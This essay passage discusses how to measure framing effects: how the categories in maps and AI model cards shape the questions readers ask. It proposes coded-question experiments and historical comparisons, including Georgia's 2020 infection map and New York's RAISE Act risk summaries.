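Harley might have replied that all of these experiments miss the most important effect. A map's categories influence which questions its readers think to ask, and two layouts of the same card share their categories. If neither layout has a chapter on jobs, neither group will think about jobs, and the framing effect will be zero. The error may be zero too, because experts who have spent years with such cards could have the same blind spot. Normanton makes this argument about maps in *From Data to Policy*, a slide presentation from the map-software company Avenza Systems, saying that they "structure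 the conceptual space in which decisions become thinkable".

Open-ended questions can capture part of this effect. Before anyone sees a card, researchers could ask participants what they would want to know about a new model. One group would then read a card with an added chapter on, say, users' mental health, and another would read the card without it. Everyone would finish by writing questions to the developer of a different model, and coders who didn't know which card each person had read would sort those questions by subject. If 30% of the first group asked about mental health and 5% of the second did, the added chapter would have changed what people thought to ask. Researchers could also use the emails that Bogucka and colleagues collected, if they coded them for missing subjects as well as quality.

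Such an experiment covers one reading, whereas Harley was writing about habits that build up over years. *Dynamic Persuasion*, a set of experiments on partisan media, found that a short article or video could influence people for up to a week. Its calculations suggest that measuring the combined effect of repeated exposure would take an unrealistic number of participants. The lack of experimental evidence for slow effects is therefore only weak evidence against them, though it doesn't support them either.

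The remaining option is historical comparison, which works best when a format changes on a known date. Georgia's health department added its link to a map of infection rates on 12 April 2020, so a historian could check whether rural newspapers began to describe the virus differently. The effect might be hard to find, since Engel and colleagues report that local newspapers kept featuring the maps of counts. Georgia also reopened businesses that spring, which would have changed the coverage anyway.

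New York's RAISE Act offers a similar opportunity, because from January 2027 it will require developers to publish summaries of catastrophic risks. Researchers could count the questions state legislators ask about AI in the year before and the year after. Suppose the share about catastrophic risks rises from 10% to 18%, while the share about mental health, which the summaries needn't cover, rises from 10% to 12%. The six-point difference between the two increases would be an estimate of the summaries' effect on the legislators' agenda. The estimate could easily be too high, because legislators were already worried about catastrophes when they passed the law, and a serious incident in 2027 would prompt the same questions even if no one had read a summary.
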